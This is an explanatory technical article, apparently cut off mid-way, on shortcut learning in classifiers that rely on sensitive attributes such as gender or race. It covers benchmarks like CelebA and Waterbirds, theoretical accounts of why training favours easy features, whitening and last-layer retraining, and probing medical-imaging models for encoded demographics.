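# Shortcut learning on sensitive attributes, and retraining the last layers as a remedy

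## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts from a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but may not do so elsewhere. A much-studied example is predicting whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, using CelebA, a database of celebrity faces introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, a little under 1%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on this task. It classified 94.8% of all test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men (74 of 180), which is worse than random guessing. The natural explanation is that the network had learned to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair, even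 when the hair was clearly visible.

Hair colour is the core feature in this task because it is relevant to the label wherever the model is used. Gender is the shortcut feature. Many papers say "spurious feature" instead, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous. Gender, like race and age, is also a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic of a person that a decision should not improperly depend on. Many shortcuts, such as the grass behind a cow, have nothing to do with sensitive attributes.

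Skew, a difference in how common the label is among people with and without an attribute, creates the opportunity for a shortcut. In CelebA's training images, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinical protocols might produce a dataset in which patients with pacemakers are unusually likely to have heart failure. A network trained on those X-rays could then predict heart failure by detecting the pacemaker, making little use of the heart's appearance.

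### When a correlation counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a correlation that a model learns from its training data but that doesn't hold in new settings. Older adults run a greater risk of pneumonia in general, so if a network uses signs of age to detect pneumonia, that correlation will still hold at other hospitals. Jabbour and colleagues don't count such correlations as shortcuts, because they help the model in new settings too.

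Whether the correlation is causal doesn't matter much. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, but some correlations of that kind are dependable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which predict each other fairly well because the phase of the moon drives both. Of the 287 machine-learning papers it reviewed, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common test, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation generalises to new data. Another 80 used harm as the criterion.

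Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which data a feature must generalise to, and CelebA supports their objection. About 20% of the women in its test set are blond, compared with 2.3% of the men, so the skew is nearly as strong there as in training. Gender therefore generalises quite well on the usual test. It counts as a shortcut only because the people who set the task decided that the model should report the hair colour in the picture for everyone, including blond men. That decision is reasonable, but it cannot be inferred from the data. A separate worry about sensitive attributes is that a correlation might hold everywhere and still be an unfair basis for a decision about a person.

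*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of the problem, grouping scattered failures under one name. It classifies decision rules by where they work. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on new data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. The intended rule still works when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fitted the training images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels,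 since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those images favoured shape, the rule the researchers intended.

Shortcut learning was known before 2020 and still goes by several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that research on "simplicity bias", "distributionally robust optimization" and the "Clever Hans effect" addresses the same failure in communities that seldom cite one another. The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

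### The parts of a network

To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero, and hands a new list to the next layer. All the layers before the last make up the encoder, e, which turns an image x into a list e(x). In the network that Jabbour and colleagues used, this list is 1,024 numbers long. The last layer, also called the head, has one weight for each of these numbers. It computes a weighted sum and squeezes the total into a probability:

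p(x) = σ(w · e(x) + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here w stands for the weights of the last layer and b for a constant. The encoder holds the vast majority of the network's weights.

In a much simplified example, suppose e(x) contains just two numbers. The first is 1 for light hair and 0 for dark, and the second is 1 for a woman's face and 0 for a man's. If both weights are 2 and b is −3, a blond woman scores 1, which σ turns into a 73% probability of "blond". A blond man scores −1, or 27%, so the model misclassifies him even though e(x) encodes his hair color correctly. If the weights are instead 4 and 0, and b is −2, he scores 2, or 88%, and the model classifies everyone else correctly too. Real encoders spread a concept over many numbers, so nobody can just set a "gender weight" to zero, but the example shows that a fault can lie entirely in w.

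Training is the process that sets the weights. The network makes predictions on labelled examples, and a loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a penalty, which grows as the probability given to the right answer shrinks. An optimisation algorithm then nudges every weight, in the encoder and the last layer alike, in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, and repeats this many times. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, does only this. It minimises

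(1/n) Σ ℓ(p(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the n training examples, where yᵢ is the correct label of example i. Every example counts once, so blond men supply 0.85% of the terms in CelebA, and the formula contains no correction for that.

Researchers rarely start from random weights. In transfer learning, they reuse weights from one task for another. For their work on faces and birds in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training such a network further on the new task is called fine-tuning. Freezing a layer means keeping its weights fixed while others change. Freezing the whole encoder leaves only w and b to fit, which amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the numbers in e(x). Two remedies for shortcuts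 use this step. One learns the encoder on unbiased data and fits the last layer on biased data, and the other learns the encoder on biased data and refits the last layer on balanced data.

A shallow feature, such as a colour, a texture or a single word, is simple to compute from the input, and a network learns it early in training. "Shallow" does not refer to the feature's position in the network. A network can work out the background colour in its first layers and carry that information through the rest, so that it appears in e(x) and receives a weight in w. This is why changing the last layer can affect how much a prediction depends on shallow features.

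Researchers define "simple" in different ways. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) define simple features as those that lie along the directions in which the data vary most (the directions with large eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Neither definition makes an attribute simple just because it is sensitive. Delzer and Bender test correction methods against shortcuts as different as a colour cast over the image and the gender of the person in it. A colour cast is about as simple as a feature can be, whereas a network has to infer gender from some combination of face shape, hair, make-up and clothing.

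### Groups, and what an average hides

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share the same label y and the same value of the attribute a. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes each group as the pair g = (y, a). For example, two hair labels and two genders give four groups. A minority group, such as blond men, is rare in training because its label and attribute go against the usual pairing. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

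The Waterbirds dataset, built by Sagawa and colleagues, can be used to check by hand why the average is not enough. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is the background, water or land. The table shows the group sizes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) and the result of a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

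| Group | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,225 | all right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,225 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | all right |

On the training images the rule is right 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 times out of 4,795, which is 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero. A subtler failure hides even better: a model that classified every image correctly except the 56 waterbirds on land, and got all of those wrong, would still score 98.8%. (The order of the groups matters here. Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers beside a list that starts with waterbirds on water. The table has the right order, because Sagawa and colleagues put 5% of each kind of bird on the wrong background, and 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds is 56.)

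The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so predicting the bird from the background alone is right exactly half the time. But papers usually report a weighted average, in which each group's test accuracy counts in proportion to its share of the training data. The background rule scores 95% on that average, so a high reported average doesn't show that a model ignores the background.

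Real networks fall between the background rule and perfect accuracy. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. That network had classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so it failed only on new images. When they stopped training early, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy to 6.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues, also with ordinary training, report 98.1% and 74.9%. Across these three runs of ordinary training, average accuracy varies by about four points and worst-group accuracy by nearly seventy, so a remedy can look better or worse depending on which run it is compared with.

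Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to have already thought of the attribute and labelled it, at least in the test data. The estimate is also imprecise when the worst group is very small, as it often is. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so the 41.1% figure has a standard error of almost four percentage points, and small gaps between methods on that benchmark may be due to chance.

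Medical studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Jabbour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for identifying a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, which means that the network correctly ranks a random pair of one male and one female patient 96 times in 100. Like average accuracy, AUROC does not measure performance on each group separately. The background rule has an AUROC of 0.95 on the Waterbirds training images and 0.5 on the test images, so AUROC reveals a shortcut only when the correlation does not hold in the test data.

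### The four standard benchmarks

Most of the evidence on last-layer retraining comes from four datasets, and only two of them involve a sensitive attribute.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Some of the bird labels are known to be wrong. The shortcut is the background, such as a lake, so a model that relies on it doesn't treat any person unfairly.

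Gender is the sensitive attribute in CelebA, but its labels record how a face looks to someone else. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of the dataset, uses these categories but does not treat them as measures of biological sex or gender identity. It adds that the styling and selection of celebrity photographs limit how far any result applies to other pictures.

In MultiNLI, the model must classify whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is not a sensitive attribute. In the training data, 76% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. Sagawa and colleagues report that ordinary training gives 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst of the six groups.

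The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity, such as being female, Black, Muslim or LGBT. In the training data, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the others. This attribute is less directly sensitive than gender in CelebA, because it describes whom a comment is about, not who wrote it. A model that relies on it will tend to flag harmless comments because they mention a minority. Kirichenko and colleagues report that ordinary training gives 92.1% accuracy on average and 55.6% on the worst of 16 overlapping groups. Other papers, including one by Hill and colleagues, merge the identities into a single attribute with four groups, so their scores are not comparable with these.

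*HSFM* (2026) includes experiments on a variant of CelebA cut down to 5,000 blond women, 5,000 dark-haired men and only 100 images in each of the other two groups. Gender alone predicts the label 98% of the time in that version. In the full dataset, a rule that calls every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right only 55% of the time, because most of the women are not blond. Being a man is therefore strong evidence against blond hair in the full dataset, while being a woman is only weak evidence for it.

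## Why training favours the easy feature

Hair colour is visible in almost every CelebA photograph, so a network could label nearly all of its training images correctly without using gender. Ordinary training produces networks that use gender anyway. One possible reason is that the shortcut improves predictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression, that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on new data of the same kind. This can't fully explain why training favours the shortcut, because in CelebA and Waterbirds the core feature determines the label by itself, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Gender adds no information once the hair colour is known, and a model that used only hair colour could bring the training loss to zero.

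### A worked example with two features

Suppose a core feature c and a shortcut feature s each equal +1 or −1, and the label y always equals c. The model receives the input x = (c, 5s). Both features can be recovered exactly from x, but the shortcut's number has five times the magnitude. In the training data c and s always agree, so the only distinct inputs are (1, 5), with label +1, and (−1, −5), with label −1. A linear model computes the score w₁c + 5w₂s and predicts its sign.

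Many weight vectors classify this data perfectly. For example, (1, 0) uses only the core feature and (0, 0.2) uses only the shortcut, and both give scores of exactly +1 and −1. With the logistic loss, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction yx for each training example, and here yx = (1, 5) for both examples. If the weights start at zero, every step adds five times as much to w₂ as to w₁, so w₂ stays five times as large as w₁ however long training runs.

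There is another way to reach the same answer, and it generalises better. Call y(w · x) the margin of an example, which is positive when the model is right. Among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, look for those with the smallest squared norm, w₁² + w₂². The only constraint is w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that satisfies it points along (1, 5):

w = (1, 5)/26.

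Its squared norm is 1/26, or about 0.038. Using the shortcut alone costs 0.04, and using the core feature alone costs 1.

With these weights the score is (1/26)c + (25/26)s, so the shortcut supplies 25/26 of it, or about 96%. The factor of five counts twice because it increases the shortcut's weight and then multiplies that weight when the model computes a score. For a new case with c = +1 and s = −1, the score is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, so the model gets it wrong even though the core feature was in the input and perfectly reliable.

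### Why high-variance directions are cheap

The smallest-norm solution matters because gradient descent on logistic regression is known to converge to its direction when some set of weights classifies all the training data correctly. Scaling up such weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit during training, even as their direction converges. The smallest-norm solution is called the max-margin classifier because it keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary.

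Holstege and colleagues use this to show which features such a classifier will rely on. After subtracting the mean from the data, they look for weights that

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The covariance matrix of the data can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and λₖ, the k-th entry of Λ, is the variance of the data along the k-th direction. The next step is a change of coordinates. Let z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx and v = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw. Then w · x = v · z, so every prediction stays the same, but the norm becomes

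‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

Here vₖ is the amount by which the score changes when an input moves one standard deviation along direction k. The same influence on the score requires 25 times less squared weight along a direction with variance 25 than along one with variance 1. To reach a given margin, training therefore favours directions with high variance. An explicit penalty on the squared weights, which most practitioners add to logistic regression, has the same effect when no weights can separate the data.

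If the discount sustains a shortcut, removing it should weaken the shortcut. Whitening does this by rescaling the data so that every direction has equal variance, which amounts to using z in place of x and makes every λₖ equal to 1. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned networks on three benchmarks, then fitted a last layer to each encoder's outputs with and without whitening. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds. The gain on CelebA was also significant, but on MultiNLI they found no gain distinguishable from chance. Standardisation, which is more common, scales each output separately and leaves the correlations between outputs in place. On Waterbirds it scored 23.6 points lower than whitening, which implies that it was about ten points worse than leaving the outputs unscaled.

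On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier's weights towards low-variance directions, as it did on the image datasets, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and that a model may need them to do the task. The method relies on the high-variance directions being the spurious ones, which seems right for backgrounds but wrong for negation. Whitening before a refit on group-balanced data also helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks, probably because the balanced refit had already moved the weights away from the high-variance directions.

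Whitening cannot help when the two features agree perfectly. In the example above, all the training data lie on the line through (1, 5), so only one direction varies and there is nothing to equalise. Whitening turns each input into a single number, +1 or −1, and translating the solution back gives (1, 5)/26 again. Even dividing the shortcut by five by hand would only make the weights equal, giving a score of zero whenever c and s conflict. The training data contain no information about which feature is the core one.

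This changes when the shortcut disagrees with the label in a few training cases. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the whitened solution on synthetic data. Both features are slightly noisy, the shortcut is again scaled by five, and the data also include many irrelevant numbers. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training cases, as in their simulation, the formula gives the core feature a weight of about 0.97 and the shortcut an influence of about 0.02. As agreement approaches 100%, the two features' influences become closer to equal.

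### What the network learns first

Real datasets contain cases where the core feature and the shortcut disagree. In the two-feature example, a single training case with c = +1 and s = −1 would move all of the weight to the core feature in the max-margin solution, which is why refitting on balanced data can work. Yet the gender shortcut in CelebA persists even though the dataset includes more than a thousand blond men. The order in which a network learns features partly explains this.

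Two groups drew many researchers' attention to this in 2020. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) started from the widespread belief that networks generalise well because training finds simple functions first. They defined a feature as simpler if a classifier that uses only that feature needs fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary to reach its best possible accuracy. For example, colour separates white swans from most bears with one straight cut, while shape needs a more complicated boundary but also classifies polar bears correctly.

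In their best-known experiment, the researchers stacked two pictures into one image, a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone. Relying on the simple feature was harder to defend in a second experiment, where it gave the right answer 95% of the time and several complex features gave it every time. The networks still used only the simple feature, and reached about 95% on new data from the same source. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. This preference for simple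 features, which the field came to call simplicity bias, can therefore lower ordinary test accuracy too.

It is not yet known how extreme the bias is on natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the evidence came from semi-synthetic datasets, because nobody had a general definition of a feature to apply to real ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the stacked images and disputes the original interpretation. Taking the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the network as the most important features, it finds that networks generally do learn the photograph. A network can evidently contain a feature that doesn't affect its answers, and experiments that try to decode such features are directly relevant to whether a new last layer can recover them.

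Gradient starvation would produce this bias. A training example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. This factor equals 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. At the start m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once a quickly learned shortcut has raised the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of what it was. The majority examples then contribute almost nothing more to training, although they contain most of the evidence from which the network could have learned the core feature. The exceptions, for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, still have large gradients, but there are few of them.

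*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a narrower case, in which frequent features within a class slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues measured a network's final response to each feature and defined starvation as what happens when strengthening one feature reduces the response to another. They proved that, in very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are coupled in a particular way.

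Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from growing ever more confident because of one feature. They tested it on telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training got 23.7% of the test images right and spectral decoupling got 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points. These are large gains, although in the digit experiment they tuned every method on the test images. The decoupled network had still learned colour. When the digit was erased from coloured images, it relied on colour as the ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so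 on complete images the shape of the digit could outweigh colour.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give a proof for a less idealised network, which has one hidden layer and is trained with standard minibatch SGD. The label depends on the core feature, whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can capture. A third input is a linear shortcut. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts far ahead. By the time the core feature could matter, the margins on the majority examples are so large that its gradient has nearly vanished. If the share of minority examples, where the shortcut fails, shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

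Starvation need not be permanent, however. When exceptions make up a large enough fixed share of the data, the errors on them eventually halt and reverse the shortcut's growth. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some neurons began to learn the core feature after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. They do not fully prove this case, but they analyse a single idealised neuron, in which the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about three times as high with 5% exceptions as with 1%.

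### Memorising the exceptions

A network can also memorise exceptions one at a time. We can extend the two-feature example by giving each training case a private number, equal to 10 for that case and 0 for every other. In a photograph, incidental details could play this part. With the shortcut-only weights, (0, 0.2), an exception gets a margin of −1 from the shortcut and needs another 2 from its private number, which a weight of 0.2 supplies (with the appropriate sign). That weight adds 0.04 to the squared norm. The total squared norm is then 0.04 for the shortcut plus 0.04 for each exception, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. With fewer than 24 exceptions, following the shortcut and memorising the rest gives the smaller norm, no matter how many ordinary cases the dataset contains. This solution classifies every training case correctly but gets new exceptions wrong, because it has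 no memorised weights for them.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes an argument of this kind for a core feature that is noisier than the shortcut. A model that relies on the noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all n training examples, so its squared norm grows in proportion to n. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number, and its norm is the smaller of the two when the minority is small enough.

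They also varied the size of real networks, weighting the training examples so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group at test time, while the largest ones fitted every training image and misclassified more than 60%. These results don't show that large networks cause shortcuts, because with ordinary training the worst group did badly at every size.

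The norm argument explains why the weighting stopped working. Once a model can fit all of its training data, multiplying an example's loss by a constant does not change the constraints that define the max-margin solution, so the solution stays the same even if the loss on every blond man is multiplied by a hundred. Deleting majority examples does change the solution, because a model that used the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, with equal numbers from each group, and a large network trained on this subset misclassified just 15.1% of its worst group.

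Puli and colleagues dispute the emphasis on model size. In their experiment, the core feature predicted the label perfectly, while the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. They used a linear model with 300 weights to fit 1,000 examples, too few weights to memorise arbitrary data. The model still reached 100% accuracy on the training set but scored below 40% on a test set with the correlation reversed. It was right on about 90% of test cases where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. A model can therefore learn a shortcut without excess capacity, though Puli and colleagues agree that it uses noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut fails.

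Puli and colleagues blame the max-margin solution and propose aiming for equal margins instead. The two-feature example shows why this could work. If the core feature contributes an amount a to the score and the shortcut an amount b, cases where the features agree have a margin of a + b, and exceptions have a margin of a − b. These margins are equal only if b is zero. Puli and colleagues built loss functions that penalise a margin for exceeding a threshold. On several vision and language tasks, these matched or beat more computationally intensive two-stage remedies, without using shortcut labels in training. Whitening works in a similar way, because the max-margin solution on whitened data minimises the average squared margin subject to the constraints. Equal margins don't help if the training data contain no exceptions.

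Small networks can amplify bias too. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-100 photographs into two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and made inversion more common in one class. They measured how much a model's predictions exaggerated the association between inversion and class. Medium-sized networks exaggerated it least, and both smaller and larger ones exaggerated it more. They suggest that a very small network can extract only the easy cue, while a very large one extracts both cues and uses the group to become more confident.

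### How easy a feature is, and how reliable

All of these accounts depend on one feature being "larger" or "simpler" than another, and Hermann and colleagues measured how much that matters after accounting for reliability. They generated data in which the core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. Networks with nonlinear units relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Similarly, when the colours of a circle and a square in a picture indicated the label, a standard image network relied on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when it was less reliable. This may be why backgrounds make such effective shortcuts. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds in the wrong habitat.

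For networks with one hidden layer, they derived an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ rises with its reliability. The two-feature example gives a similar result. Let α be the share of training cases in which the shortcut agrees with the label. When all the weights are zero, the average gradient update to the core and shortcut weights is proportional to (1, 5(2α − 1)), so the shortcut's weight grows faster at first whenever α is above 0.6. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for very wide networks, where the shortcut leads early in training if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength.

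Hermann and colleagues' results for linear models seem to contradict the max-margin account. Their models showed almost no bias towards the larger feature, and they proved that linear networks should show none, whereas the linear models of Puli and colleagues and of Holstege and colleagues were strongly biased. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used two overlapping classes and no irrelevant numbers to memorise, so no linear rule could classify everything correctly. The loss then reaches its minimum at a particular set of weights, and making a feature five times larger makes its weight five times smaller. The max-margin result applies when the model can fit all of its training data, as large networks usually can.

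Ease and reliability may also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how available a shortcut was to a network and found that this measure rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the more basic possibility that training favours whatever patterns occur disproportionately often, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. Experiments that vary simplicity while holding frequency fixed, such as those with the stacked images, are evidence against frequency as a complete explanation, but they don't show whether simplicity or frequency matters more in photographs of people.

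The amount of training data also affects which feature a model learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, where a description consists of a rule and a list of corrections to it. A complicated rule takes longer to write down, but only once, while the list of corrections to a simple rule grows with every new exception. With enough data, the more complex core feature therefore gives the shorter description. The theory also predicts that in some regimes a small dataset keeps a model from learning complex, unreliable cues.

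Training choices can also affect how much a network relies on the easy feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and that the digit came to dominate only later. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared optimisation algorithms on digit images with a pixel that revealed the label. Standard gradient descent learned the dominant feature first, while Muon, a newer algorithm, learned both features at about the same time. Gradient descent therefore did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but worse when the pixel was bright enough to dominate.

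### When a sensitive attribute becomes a shortcut

A sensitive attribute becomes a shortcut under the same conditions as a background or a bright pixel, because nothing in these mechanisms is specific to people. It has to be skewed and easy to read from the input compared with the core feature. These two factors multiply in the condition above, so early in training the network gains nothing from using an attribute with no skew, however conspicuous it is, and little from using a heavily skewed one that is very hard to read.

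Hall and colleagues' experiments fit this. They found that networks did not exaggerate the association between group and class when the groups were equally common in both classes, and generally exaggerated it more as the skew increased. Networks exaggerated the association heavily early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, but understated it when the class was easier.

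In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested how easily networks pick up real sensitive attributes, using UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained networks on faces where all three attributes predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on faces where the attributes conflicted. Three different kinds of network all relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. The researchers attribute the reliance on ethnicity to skin colour, since colour was also by far the strongest cue in a parallel experiment with geometric shapes. None of the three attributes fully explained the networks' answers, so some unlabelled cue probably played a part. The ranking comes from small, cropped face pictures and may not carry over to other inputs.

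Jabbour and colleagues showed that a network can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, but they did not show that a network trained to detect a disease would use that information. Whether it does depends on how skewed the disease is between men and women in the training data, and on whether the signs of the disease, which are the core feature, are harder to learn than the signs of sex.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can be less accurate on one group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are harder for the network to learn.

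## How to tell whether a model uses a sensitive attribute

A model uses a sensitive attribute if changing the information about that attribute in the encoder's output, e(x), would change the model's predictions. A model can encode an attribute, meaning that the attribute can be read from e(x), without using it. In the earlier two-number example, e(x) recorded gender perfectly, but only one of the two sets of last-layer weights used it, so inspecting e(x) alone can't distinguish the two models. Unequal accuracy between groups doesn't prove that a model uses the attribute either.

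### Reading the attribute from images and features

Much of the concern about medical images goes back to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally think impossible. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. The AUROC was about 0.96 or higher when they tested a network on a different hospital's collection, and 0.81 on mammograms.

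The researchers looked for an explanation of how the networks recognised race but didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. The networks still recognised race in images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. They also usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

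Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to detect race, so their results show that the images contain information about it. The results leave open whether a network trained to detect a disease also picks up this information and uses it. They nevertheless conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". They base this on their own result and other researchers' reports of unequal performance, without an experiment that connects the two.

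A probe measures how well the attribute can be predicted from a disease model's features. The researcher trains a network to detect disease, freezes its encoder, and fits a new last layer that predicts the attribute from the features e(x). This requires each patient's attribute and produces a score such as an AUROC. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) used this method and found age, race and sex encoded in disease models from radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology.

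Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the probe itself. They applied it to four encoders, using X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and obtained these AUROCs for race:

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
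| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as accurately from the ImageNet network's features as from the disease models' features, even though the ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays and so can't have learned to use race to detect disease. Even an untrained network preserves enough information about the image for a probe to predict race much better than chance. The probe learns its own weights from race labels, and these may be unrelated to the weights the disease model applies to the same features.

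Glocker and colleagues conclude that a model that uses an attribute will have a high probe score for it, but that a high score doesn't prove the model uses it. The first claim may not hold for linear probes, which are the most common kind. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) erased most of the linearly readable information about sex from the features of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, but a small nonlinear probe still identified sex with an AUROC of 0.994. A model with a nonlinear head could therefore use an attribute even when a linear probe scores low.

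A probe can also pick up something that is only correlated with the attribute. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were worse, generalised poorly, and seemed to depend on known confounders.

### Comparing the disease prediction with the attribute

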